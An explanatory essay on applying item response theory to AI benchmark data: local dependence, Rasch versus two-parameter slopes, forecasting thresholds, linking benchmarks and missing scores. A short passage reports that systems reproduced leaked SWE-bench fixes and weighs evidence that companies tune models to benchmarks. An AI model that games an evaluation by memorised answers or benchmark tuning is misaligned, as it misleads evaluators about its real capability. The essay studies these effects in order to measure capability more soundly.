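A fixed cut-off works poorly with few test-takers. When items are independent, Q3 has a standard error of about 1/√(number of systems), which is 0.07 for 192 systems. A set of 5,000 independent questions has 12.5 million pairs, and with 192 systems about 35,000 of them would exceed 0.2 by chance. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) sets the cut-off by simulation. It generates data that satisfy local independence exactly, runs them through the same analysis, and chooses the cut-off that only 5% of the simulated pairs exceed. It also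 estimates ability without the two items under test, so that those items don't affect their own expected results.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used far more systems, between 3,467 and 4,680 for each of five benchmarks. The average Q3 was close to zero on all five. After a standard adjustment, the share of item pairs with a Q3 above 0.2 ranged from 0.2% for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, to 2.1% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether systems repeat common falsehoods. With this many systems, chance almost never produces a correlation of 0.2, so the dependence is real, but it affects few pairs. Li and colleagues think shared templates or topics probably cause it.

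These results are less reassuring for a scale that combines benchmarks, because Li and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately. If all the questions in a benchmark share something, such as an answer format that some systems handle badly, the ability estimate for that benchmark includes its effect and the residuals look independent. The dependence becomes visible only when the model uses one ability per system across several benchmarks.

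In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six statistical structures using results from more than 4,000 Open LLM Leaderboard systems on six benchmarks. The structures ranged from a single ability to a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. Even under the best-fitting structures, the residuals of some items were still related. Some of the more flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, which suggests that benchmark labels explain only part of the dependence between items.

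### Narrow intervals and inflated slopes

Dependent items contain less information than their number suggests. If items come in groups of equal size, and those within a group have the same residual correlation, the variance of the average result is larger than under independence by this factor:

1 + (group size − 1) × residual correlation

If each passage has five questions and the correlation between their scores is 0.3, the variance of the average score is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the questions were independent. A test of 100 such questions is then about as precise as one of 45 independent questions, and a correct confidence interval would be about 1.5 times as wide as one that ignores the passages.

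Dependence can also distort the slopes, because a two-parameter fit infers an item's slope from how closely results on it follow results on the others. For simplicity, suppose three items have continuous scores, each with a correlation of 0.5 with true ability. If the items are otherwise independent, any two of them have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Now suppose items 1 and 2 share a passage, which raises their correlation with each other to 0.6. A fit with one ability must estimate each item's correlation with that ability so that the product is 0.6 for items 1 and 2, and 0.25 for each of them with item 3. The estimates are 0.77 for items 1 and 2 and 0.32 for item 3, although the true value is 0.5 for all three.

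The fit thus greatly overstates how well the two linked items measure ability, and greatly understates how well the independent item does. The two-parameter model weights right-or-wrong items by their slopes, so the estimated ability shifts towards whatever the shared passage tests.

### Testlets and merged items

A testlet is a group of items with something in common, such as a passage. A testlet model gives each system an extra effect for each group:

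logit = slope × (ability + group effect − difficulty)

The group effects average zero across systems. Suppose five questions about one passage have slope 1 and a difficulty equal to a system's ability, but the system understands the passage unusually well and has a group effect of 1. Its chance of answering each question correctly is then 73% instead of 50%. The testlet model can attribute part of this success to the passage, whereas an ordinary model would treat five right answers as five independent signs of high ability. If the group effects are zero for all systems, the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

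Hardy and colleagues used the closely related bifactor model, which gives each question one slope for general ability and another for an ability specific to its benchmark. Both models have many more parameters to estimate, and the researcher has to know in advance which items belong together.

Merging dependent items is simpler. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies these methods to university grades, merges pairs of courses that fail the Q3 test. Using a benchmark average as one item merges all of the benchmark's questions in the same way. The fit then receives only one score, so dependent questions aren't counted as separate evidence, though dependence between benchmarks remains.

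### Splitting one benchmark in two

Ho and colleagues describe a case in which their method goes wrong. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it gets roughly twice the weight in the fit, even though no system has answered any new questions.

Suppose systems P and Q have taken benchmarks B and C, which both have difficulty 0 and slope 1. We hold the difficulties and slopes fixed, leave out the small penalty on large values, and estimate each system's ability by least squares on its scores. The best-fitting expected score is the plain average of the system's actual scores, so its estimated ability is the logit of that average. Now we split B into two halves, and each system gets the same score on each half as on the whole.

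| System | Score on B | Score on C | Ability with B whole | Ability with B split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 88% | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Q | 88% | 73% | 1.42 | 1.59 |

Before the split, both systems average 80.5%. Afterwards, P averages (73 + 73 + 88)/3, or 78%, while Q averages 83%. Q now leads by 0.32, more than a third of the 0.84 that separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 in the 2025 fit. The effect is smaller when systems have more scores. Systems in that fit had about seven scores on average, so splitting one benchmark would raise its share from one in seven to two in eight.

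The newer Bayesian ECI has the same weakness, and a split would also make its intervals too narrow.

Nobody is likely to split a benchmark deliberately, but including several similar benchmarks has much the same effect. The 2025 table included GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, which all test mathematics, so a system that is unusually good at mathematics benefits from each one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

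A question-level fit would pass the splitting test, since each answer enters once whichever benchmark it belongs to. But long benchmarks would dominate it. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, about 158 times as many as Terminal-Bench has tasks. The imbalance is smaller for frontier systems, because very easy questions provide little information about them, but the number of questions in a benchmark is still a poor guide to its importance.

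### Related systems are not independent test-takers

Many AI systems are variants of others. Developers fine-tune an existing system on extra data, merge several into one, or distil a large system by training a smaller one on its outputs. Item response theory can handle systems with similar ability, because it estimates each system's ability separately. Shared quirks are a problem, though, because if twenty variants of one system all fail a question that their ability should let them solve, their failures count as twenty pieces of evidence that the question is hard, when there may be only one.

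The formula for grouped questions also applies to families of systems. If 2,000 systems come in families of 20, with a residual correlation of 0.2 within each family, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so they provide about as much information on a question as 417 independent systems. Large leaderboards therefore do less to fix the shortage of test-takers than their size suggests.

Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average probability on MMLU questions about government and politics, and systems derived from the open model Mistral mostly formed a separate band. Takayama and Shimizu warn that related systems can violate the assumption of independence behind their standard errors.

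Hofmann and colleagues dealt with the problem by excluding fine-tuned, merged and distilled systems, which is one reason they had only 102. This is harder with frontier systems, because companies often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Li and colleagues kept thousands of systems and tested the calibration on model families they had left out of it, and the question parameters still worked reasonably well.

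Hardy and colleagues kept the variants too, but added an effect for each contributor, the person or organisation that submitted a system. Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, and the systems' architecture for 4%. They then re-ranked the systems by general ability, adjusting for contributors and other features of the leaderboard. The new ranking broadly resembled the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the systems originally in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those originally in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

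## Does it matter whether all items share one slope?

The Rasch model gives every item the same slope, while the two-parameter model estimates a slope for each. On AI data, the two models often rank systems in nearly the same order. Their forecasts of when a system will reach a given score can still differ by a year or more, because the slope determines how much more ability the system needs to reach it.

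### Counting right answers or weighting them

Suppose systems P and Q answer the same three questions, all of difficulty 0, and each gets two right. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of ability is the value at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. P and Q therefore both get an estimate of ln(2/1), or about 0.69, regardless of which two questions each answered correctly.

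Now suppose the questions have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2. The two-parameter model weights each right answer by the question's slope, and the best estimate of ability is the value at which the expected weighted total equals the actual one. P missed the question with slope 2, and Q missed the one with slope 0.5.

| System | Right answers | Rasch ability | Weighted total | Two-parameter ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
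| P | 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 1.5 | −0.19 |
| Q | 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 1.35 |

P answered two of the three questions correctly, yet its estimated ability is below the difficulty of all three. This makes sense if the slopes are right, because a question with a steep slope separates systems above its difficulty from those below it fairly cleanly, and a wrong answer is therefore strong evidence of low ability. But if the slope of 2 is an artifact of the calibration data, P's estimate is 0.9 units lower for no good reason.

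In the Rasch model, the number of right answers is a sufficient statistic for ability. This makes a Rasch score easy to check, because anyone with the item difficulties and a count of right answers can reproduce it.

### Comparisons that do not depend on the items

If systems A and B take the same item, the Rasch formula gives:

logit of A − logit of B = ability of A − ability of B

The item's difficulty cancels out, so if A's ability is one unit above B's, A's odds of success are 2.7 times B's on every item. In the two-parameter model, the ability gap is multiplied by the item's slope, so the same gap makes A's odds 1.6 times B's on an item with slope 0.5 and 7.4 times B's on one with slope 2.

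Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It also allows two questions to be compared without knowing any system's ability. Among systems that got exactly one of the two right, the odds that it was question 1 rather than question 2 are exp(difficulty of 2 − difficulty of 1), whatever the systems' abilities. If 73 systems solved only question 1 and 27 solved only question 2, question 2 is harder by ln(73/27), or about 1 unit. Apart from chance, the estimate should be the same for weak and strong systems. This is attractive for AI because the systems available for calibration are not a representative sample of any population.

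*The Masked Advantage* (2026) relies on this cancellation to study how well systems can use cultural knowledge in different languages. It assumes that a multiple-choice question is equally hard in every language, so comparing a system's log-odds on the same question in two languages removes the difficulty and leaves only the change in the system's ability. This assumption is the method's weak point. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) found that some questions became easier or harder when translated, even after adjusting for each language's overall difficulty.

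Specific objectivity is a property of the formula, so real data have it only if the items share a slope. Fitting a Rasch model to items with different slopes doesn't make comparisons independent of the items.

Letting each item have its own slope adds only limited flexibility. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that the system with the higher ability still has the higher predicted chance of success on every item.

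### Are the units equal?

Many followers of Rasch make a stronger claim, that only equal slopes produce equal units of measurement. On a Rasch scale, a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every item, wherever the system started. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which fits a separate slope to each benchmark, the same ten-point gain multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

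For this reason, the Rasch school rewrites or removes items with unusual slopes instead of adding a parameter to the model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies this tradition to AI evaluation and requires the data to fit the model.

Defenders of the two-parameter model can reply that its intervals are consistent too, because equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. That factor differs between benchmarks because each has its own slope. Qu and colleagues proved that two-parameter fits with identical predictions must rank systems in the same order, and the formula also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between systems.

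Removing items also changes what an index measures. An index restricted to benchmarks with slopes near ARC-AGI's would lose WeirdML and measure whatever the remaining benchmarks have in common. This is a bigger problem for an index with 59 benchmarks than for an exam board with thousands of spare questions.

A more basic objection applies to both models. The units are equal only because we chose to measure in log-odds. Suppose we define strength as exp(ability) and hardness as exp(difficulty). The Rasch formula becomes:

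p = strength / (strength + hardness)

Every prediction stays the same, but abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have become strengths of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The two steps between them were equal, and now the second is 2.7 times the first. No set of scores could show which scale is the true measure of ability. For AI benchmarks, even the shape of the curve is uncertain, since Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line predicted hidden scores as well as the S-shaped curve did.

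The Rasch school is right that equal slopes give a unit the same meaning across a set of items. A system that gains one unit a year multiplies its odds of success on each item by the same factor each year, but this doesn't show that its capability is growing in equal steps in any broader sense. Forecasting requires only a trend that is steady in some unit and a reliable way to convert that unit back into scores, and the slopes matter for the conversion.

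### Which model fits AI data better?

Two information criteria are common for comparing models. Both reward a good fit and charge for extra parameters, and lower values are better:

AIC = 2 × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

BIC = ln(number of systems) × parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports the AIC and BIC for models with free and equal slopes, fitted to eight safety benchmarks and about 170 systems. The AIC was better with free slopes on all eight benchmarks, but the BIC was better with equal slopes on seven. For example, freeing the slopes on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, raised the log-likelihood by about 1,020, or 2.0 per slope. That is more than the 1 per slope needed to improve the AIC, but less than the 2.6 needed to improve the BIC.

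The researchers kept a separate slope for each item. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal slopes on every benchmark, and the fitted slopes varied about tenfold within each one. But some of that variation was noise. When the researchers split the systems into two halves, the 25 AdvBench items with the steepest slopes in one half kept, on average, only 28% of their slope in the other. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 68%. The slopes seem to differ, but by much less than a fit without these priors suggests.

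A more direct test is to hide some results and see which model predicts them best. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) did this with nine systems, each of which attempted every item 40 times. The tests covered refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions and resisting pressure to agree with the user. The Rasch model predicted the hidden results better than the two-parameter model in all four categories, and better than three more complex models in every category except refusing harmful requests. On the visible results, however, the BIC favoured the most complex models. Forty attempts make each result precise, but each slope is estimated from only nine systems, and the flexible models probably overfitted to those systems. Many of the estimated slopes were at the limits the researchers had set.

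*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found a similar pattern on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Rasch predicted hidden responses better than free slopes with a single ability, but free slopes were slightly better with three, with a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.258 against 0.263. The Rasch error fell from 0.330 with one ability to 0.263 with three, so the number of abilities mattered far more than the slopes. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) also reports that simpler models sometimes beat more complex ones under conventional fitting methods.

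Dhar and colleagues tested whether the parameters carry over to translated versions of a test. They ran just over 100 systems on mathematics problems and MMLU in several languages, and fitted each language separately. The more complex models usually fitted better within a language. But in the two-parameter fit to the mathematics problems, agreement across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for slope. Estimation noise is unlikely to explain this, because separate halves of the systems gave similar parameters within each language. The exact form of a question seems to affect its slope much more than its difficulty.

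They also used each model to pick the most informative half of the questions, then ranked systems left out of the calibration by their accuracy on that half. For the mathematics problems, the correlation with the ranking by accuracy on all questions was 0.972 with Rasch and 0.953 with the two-parameter model. On MMLU, the correlations were 1.000 and 0.831, although a perfect correlation from half the questions is surprising. The comparison also favoured Rasch, because plain accuracy weights all questions equally, as Rasch does.

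For the order of systems or items, the choice often makes little difference:

- In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), slopes ranged from 0.27 to 8.11 and both criteria were better with free slopes, yet the two models' ability estimates had a correlation of 0.977.
- In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which used 32 systems, freeing the slopes left the order of difficulty almost unchanged, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across three sets of problems.
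- *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found a larger effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The median slope was 2.63 for computer science and 0.77 for engineering, and the ranking by two-parameter ability had a correlation of only 0.857 with the ranking by accuracy.

These results support the Rasch model, or strong priors on the slopes, when a fit has thousands of questions and few systems. Free slopes are easier to justify when the items are whole benchmarks, as in the ECI, because the fit then estimates only a few dozen slopes from hundreds of systems.

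### Floors and ceilings

A third parameter sets a floor for guessing, and a fourth sets a ceiling below 100%. Leaving out a real floor makes weak systems look stronger than they are. On a four-option test with a floor of 25%, a score of 40% is a fifth of the way from the floor to 100%. With a slope of 1, that score implies an ability 1.39 units below the item's difficulty, but only 0.41 below if the floor is left out.

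The extra parameters are hard to estimate, though. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adding floors improved the AIC on only one of the eight benchmarks, and adding ceilings as well improved it on none. On several benchmarks, the four-parameter model fit worse than the three-parameter model. That should be impossible for the more flexible model, so the software must have failed to find the best values. When the number of answer options is known, setting the floor by hand is safer than estimating it.

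### How the slope moves a forecast date

Suppose a company has chosen a benchmark as a warning threshold and will act when a system scores 50%. Today's best system scores 20%, a logit of −1.39, and ability is growing by one unit a year. The waiting time is:

years = (target logit − current logit) / (slope × growth per year)

The target logit is 0, so the numerator is 1.39.

| Slope of the threshold benchmark | Years from 20% to 50% |
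|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.69 |

A forecaster who assumed a slope of 1 would predict a date about eight months too late if the true slope were 2, and almost 17 months too early if it were 0.5. Predicting too late is more dangerous if the threshold marks a harmful capability.

The slopes of the other benchmarks also affect the estimated growth rate. Suppose true ability rises from 0 to 1 in a year, and we measure it with two benchmarks of difficulty 0. The frontier score rises from 50% to 88% on the benchmark with slope 2, and from 50% to 62% on the one with slope 0.5. Given the right slopes, the two-parameter model estimates growth of one unit from either benchmark. A Rasch model with slope 1 and the same difficulties uses the average score, which rises from 50% to 75%, and estimates growth of 1.11. It would estimate 2 from the steep benchmark alone and 0.5 from the shallow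 one alone.

If the threshold benchmark has slope 2, the true wait is 0.69 years, but the Rasch forecast based on both benchmarks is 1.39/1.11, or 1.25 years. If all the other benchmarks also had slope 2, the Rasch forecast would be 1.39/2, or 0.69 years, which is correct. The two errors cancel because Rasch overestimates the growth and underestimates the slope by the same factor. Assuming equal slopes therefore distorts a forecast date only when the threshold benchmark's slope differs from the slopes of the benchmarks used to measure the trend. The assumption can also distort the trend itself, because steady progress will look like an acceleration on a Rasch scale if newer benchmarks are steeper than older ones.

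The effect is large for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, whose slopes Epoch AI estimates at 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, roughly its recent pace, that would take 2.5 years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. A shared slope of 0.13 would predict about 18 months for both, which is nearly a year too short for WeirdML and seven months too long for ARC-AGI.

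The ECI's hierarchical prior on slopes is a compromise between the two models. If every slope equalled the typical value, the ECI would be a Rasch model. Epoch AI centres its prior on a spread that would put 90% of slopes between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical value, though the scores can widen or narrow this range. The forecast date for a new threshold benchmark with few scores therefore starts close to the equal-slope answer. As more systems are scored on the benchmark, the date can move by months even if the frontier's growth rate stays the same.

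## How are AI systems compared that took different tests?

We can compare two AI systems that took different tests if shared items or other systems connect those tests. Psychometricians call this linking. A long-run scale depends on linking because most systems have taken only a few of the available benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gathered 4,177 scores for 181 systems on 304 benchmarks, which covered only 7.6% of the possible pairs. Even among the 84 systems and 133 benchmarks with the most overlap, only 23.3% of the pairs had a score.

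### Shared items and shared systems

Exam boards often compare students who took different exams by including some of the same questions in each exam. For example, two groups might take exams that share 20 questions. If one group does better on those 20, it is more able, and the size of the gap shows how to adjust the results on the other questions.

AI researchers can also link tests through shared systems, since one system can take any number of tests. If several systems all do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first is harder, which lets us compare systems that took only one of the two. Li and colleagues used this method within single benchmarks. They split each benchmark's questions into subsets, calibrated the subsets separately, and then adjusted the scales until the same systems performed consistently across the subsets. This was an easy case because every system had answered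 every question.

There is much less overlap between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out systems with three or fewer benchmark scores. When they relaxed this rule, the overall results stayed similar, but more systems got surprisingly high or low ability estimates. Epoch AI likewise requires at least four results before it publishes an ECI score.

### Why one shared system is not enough

Even when shared benchmarks link every system in a table of scores, the scores may not determine how some of them compare. For example, system A might have taken only benchmark X, system C only benchmark Y, and system B both.

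| System | Logit on X | Logit on Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | – | 1 |

We give X a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so A's ability is 0 and B's is 1. B's logit on Y is −1, which puts Y's difficulty 1/slope above B's ability. C's logit on Y is 1, which puts C another 1/slope higher:

ability of C = 1 + 2 / slope of Y

The table doesn't determine that slope, which describes how scores on Y change with ability, because B gives us a score on Y at only one known ability. A slope of 1 puts C's ability at 3, while a slope of 2 puts it at 2, and both answers reproduce all four scores exactly.

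A Rasch model assumes equal slopes, so it would put C at 3. The fit would look perfect, but the 3 comes from that assumption and not from the scores. This matters for forecasting because, if A, B and C were released a year apart, an ability of 3 for C would mean that the yearly gain doubled, while an ability of 2 would mean that progress was steady.

A Bayesian fit would at least show the uncertainty. With a prior on Y's slope like the ECI's, centred on 1, the 90% interval for C would run from about 1.9 to 5.5. But the fit would still produce an average that looks precise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of sparse leaderboards for AI agents, separates three questions that people often confuse: whether the results form one connected network, whether they could in principle determine the unknown values, and whether there are enough results to estimate those values precisely.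 It warns that a valid posterior distribution doesn't show that the data determined the answer. In the example, the network is connected, but the scores can't determine C's ability.

A second shared system determines Y's slope, and therefore C's ability, if its own ability differs from B's. Suppose D has a logit of 2 on X, and so an ability of 2. If D's logit on Y is 0, which is 1 higher than B's, the slope is 1 and C's ability is 3. If D's logit on Y is 1, the slope is 2 and C's ability is 2.

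The estimate for C is less sensitive to error when B and D are far apart in ability. Suppose the true slope is 1, but D's logit on Y comes out 0.1 too high. The estimate for C then falls from 3 to 2.82 if D is at 2, and to 2.33 if D is at 1.2. Five frontier systems of nearly equal ability therefore link two benchmarks less reliably than one strong system and one weak one do.

### One joint fit or two separate fits

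In a joint fit like the ECI's, which psychometricians call concurrent calibration, the links come from whatever overlap the table contains. The alternative is to fit two tables separately and then align the scales. Since each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, the alignment takes two numbers, a stretch and a shift:

new ability = stretch × old ability + shift

Difficulties follow the same formula, and we divide the slopes by the stretch. In principle, one shared item is enough to find both the stretch and the shift, because its slope gives the stretch and its difficulty then gives the shift. System B alone wasn't enough because a shared system provides only one number, its ability.

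In practice, analysts use many shared items. Weeks (2010), in *plink*, a guide to a software package for linking, sets out the common methods. The simplest, mean-sigma, uses only the difficulties of the shared items:

stretch = standard deviation on the new scale / standard deviation on the old scale

shift = mean on the new scale − stretch × mean on the old scale

Suppose three shared benchmarks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and 1, 3 and 5 on the new one. Each new difficulty is the old one multiplied by 2 (the stretch) plus 3 (the shift), so a system with an old ability of 0.5 has a new ability of 2 × 0.5 + 3 = 4.

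Poor difficulty estimates can easily distort the mean-sigma result, because the method weights all difficulties equally, including those of very hard benchmarks, which are often poorly estimated. If the third benchmark's estimated difficulty had been 2 on the old scale instead of 1, the stretch would be 1.31 and the shift 2.56, and the same system would be at 3.2.

Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, proposed comparing whole curves instead. Their method adds up the expected scores on the shared items at many levels of ability, once with each set of parameters, and finds the stretch and shift that bring the two totals closest together. If a benchmark is far too hard for all the systems, an error in its estimated difficulty hardly matters, because the expected score is near zero either way. On data from 12 administrations of the SAT, both methods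 worked well for the verbal sections and most of the mathematics. Where mean-sigma did badly, the curve method did better, especially for the slopes.

*Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters* (Hanson and Beguin, 1999) compared the approaches on simulated exams of 60 questions, with 10 or 20 shared questions and 1,000 or 3,000 students per exam. The Stocking-Lord method had much smaller errors than mean-sigma. The joint fit usually had even smaller errors, at least partly because it estimates the shared questions from both groups' answers. When the two groups differed in ability, however, one of the two programs mostly failed to converge on a joint fit, and the Stocking-Lord alignment was more accurate on one of the two measures of error. The simulated students each had a single ability and their answers followed the formula exactly, which may not be true of real test-takers.

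Separate fits require enough results in each table to calibrate its items on its own. AI tables often have too few, because they cover a few hundred systems at most and have many empty cells. This favours the joint fit. But separate fits produce two estimates for each shared item that should agree after alignment. Hanson and Beguin mention several cases in which comparing the two sets of estimates exposed serious problems that a single set would have hidden. They suggest running separate fits as a check even when the published numbers come from a joint fit.

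Two tests with nothing in common have to be linked through a chain of other tests. Weeks describes aligning each neighbouring pair and then combining the alignments. Scaling errors multiply along the chain, so four links that each stretch the scale by 5% too much exaggerate distances at the far end by 22%. Fitting all the tests jointly has the same weakness, but it is harder to see because the links aren't listed. The link supported by the fewest results matters most, which is a concern for Anthropic's index because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones.

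### When an anchor drifts

Every linking method assumes that the anchor (the shared item or system) is the same in both sets of results. This assumption can fail in AI testing because a benchmark can keep its name while its difficulty changes.

**Leaked questions.** SWE-bench Verified asks systems to fix real bugs in public Python software, so both the problems and the original fixes are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the task description never mentions, which gives an advantage to a system that remembers the original fix.

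A leak makes a benchmark easier for newer systems only, so a fit with just one difficulty per benchmark will overestimate those systems' ability. Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect, tuning to particular benchmarks, by comparing benchmarks for which leading AI companies had reported scores with those for which they hadn't. Abilities estimated from the first group were 0.12 units higher, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is weak evidence of tuning, and it doesn't rule out a larger effect on a single benchmark.

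**Revised benchmarks.** Evaluators drop faulty tasks or publish new versions, often with little effect on scores. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and leaving out the other 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. A new version with harder tasks or a different scoring rule can change scores more. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* replaces missing scores with scores from another version only if both versions use the same scale.

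**New agent software.** According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching only the scaffold (the software through which a system acts) changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT-5.4 does better on SWE-Bench Pro with OpenAI's Codex software than with a command-line-only scaffold. Epoch AI also finds that weaker systems are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, so a new scaffold can change a benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty. If it helped every system equally, we could treat the change as a lower difficulty alone.

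A system given a larger compute budget can use more tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, so it can reason for longer and try more fixes before it has to submit an answer.

Epoch AI changed several of these conditions at once on 12 February 2026. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, it made major upgrades to the scaffold, the task environments, and the token limits. When it retested key systems, they performed significantly better, although the systems themselves had not changed. Epoch AI numbered the new setup 2.0.0, and its default chart now leaves out all earlier results.

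Suppose an upgrade to Epoch AI's software raises a system's score from 60% to 70%. The logit of the score rises from 0.41 to 0.85, so on an item with a slope of 1, the system's estimated ability rises by 0.44 units. If a table mixed old and new scores in one column, retested systems would appear to improve relative to the others, and a trend line would show progress that came from the software.

One solution is to treat the two versions of the benchmark as separate items and link them through the retested systems. As with X and Y, this requires at least two shared systems of different ability. The drawback is that, like any split, it gives the benchmark extra weight. Dropping the old scores avoids the extra weight but removes evidence about every system that Epoch AI didn't retest.

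### Why old scores move after a refit

New data can change an old system's estimate even when no anchor has drifted. In the three-system example, a fit whose prior favours a slope of 1 would put C near 3. If a fourth system, D, then takes both benchmarks and its results suggest a slope of 2, the next fit moves C's estimate towards 2, even though C has taken no new tests.

Rescaling can also change the published score of a system whose estimated ability stays the same. Suppose we publish the abilities on a scale that sets A at 130 and C at 150, much as the ECI does with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Before D's results are added, B is a third of the way from A to C, at 136.7, and afterwards it is halfway, at 140. Although B's raw ability is 1 both times, its published score rises by 3.3 points because the estimate for C falls.

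The ECI's inputs change often. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that it was using seven newly added benchmarks. A forecaster should therefore download all the scores again after every refit instead of adding each new system's score to an old list.

*IRT Equating using mirt* lists anchored calibration alongside joint and separate fits. Anchored calibration fixes the shared items' difficulties and slopes at their earlier estimates while it estimates those of the new items, so any errors in the earlier estimates remain. This is a serious drawback for AI, because a hard benchmark's difficulty is first estimated from only a few low scores.

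### Removing anchors in turn

A simple way to test a link is to remove one anchor (a shared benchmark) at a time and see how far the results move. Suppose three anchors connect an old table to a new one, all slopes are equal, and the anchors imply shifts of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1. The average shift is 1.4. Without the first anchor it is 1.6, without the second 1.55, and without the third 1.05. The third has the most influence and disagrees with the other two, so we would inspect it for leaks or a changed setup. With only two anchors, we could see a disagreement but not which anchor caused it, and with one we couldn't see any disagreement.

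*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* applied this test to the nine systems behind its scale. The researchers removed each system in turn, recalibrated the items and placed the missing system on the new scale. The largest shifts in ability across the four test categories were between 0.03 and 0.08 logits. They point out that the calibration groups overlapped heavily, so the result doesn't show that the scale would hold for a completely different set of systems.

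Ho and colleagues re-estimated yearly progress 100 times, each time removing a random group of benchmarks. The median estimate was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 when all the benchmarks were included, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The average trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, though the ability estimates for individual systems could still change more. They also tested replacing WinoGrande as the anchor, but this is less informative about how different tests are linked, because it mostly relabels the scale and removes no scores.

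Removing anchors one at a time can't detect a change that affects all of them equally. If every shared benchmark has leaked to the same extent, the anchors will give consistent results and the link will still be wrong. New, unpublished questions of the same kind can reveal a leak, and retesting old systems can reveal a change in the setup, if their developers still offer them.

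## What happens when scores are missing for a reason?

Most cells in a table of AI benchmark scores are empty, and the software that fits the scale skips them. Skipping a score is harmless or misleading depending on why it is missing.

### Three kinds of gap

*Inference and missing data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analysis can ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Rubin's theory leads to three cases.

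In the simplest case, scores are missing completely at random. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that every value then has the same chance of being missing. This happens, for example, when an evaluator can afford only half of the planned tests and chooses them at random.

Scores are "missing at random" if whether a score is missing depends only on the recorded data. Suppose an evaluator runs FrontierMath only on systems that scored above 50% on GPQA Diamond, and all the GPQA Diamond scores are in the table. The gaps in the FrontierMath scores aren't random in the everyday sense, but they fit the definition because the evaluator's rule uses only scores we can see.

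Scores are "missing not at random" if the chance that a score is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for the recorded data. This happens when a company runs a benchmark, dislikes the result and doesn't publish it.

A likelihood-based fit finds the parameter values that make the recorded scores most probable. Rubin showed that such a fit, including a Bayesian one, can ignore the first two kinds of gap if the parameters that govern the gaps are also distinct from those that govern the scores. Eggen and Verhelst (2011), in *Item calibration in incomplete testing designs*, applied this result to item response theory. They caution that it guarantees only that likelihoods are compared correctly, not that the estimates will approach the true values as data accumulate.

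### Why strong systems can take harder tests

Suppose half of all systems have ability 2 and half have ability 0, and a hard benchmark has difficulty 2 and slope 1. The strong systems would score 50% on it and the weak ones 12%. The average would be 31% if every system took the benchmark but 50% if only the strong ones did, which would make the benchmark look too easy. The item response fit also uses the strong systems' scores on easier benchmarks, which put their ability at 2, so their 50% score implies a difficulty of 2 whether or not the weak systems took the test.

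Exam boards select test-takers this way on purpose. In one design that Eggen and Verhelst describe, every student answers three medium questions. Students with at most one right answer then get four easier questions, and the others get four harder ones. The missing answers are missing at random as long as the first three answers stay in the data. Likewise, if evaluators used a benchmark to decide which systems to test further, its scores should stay in the table.

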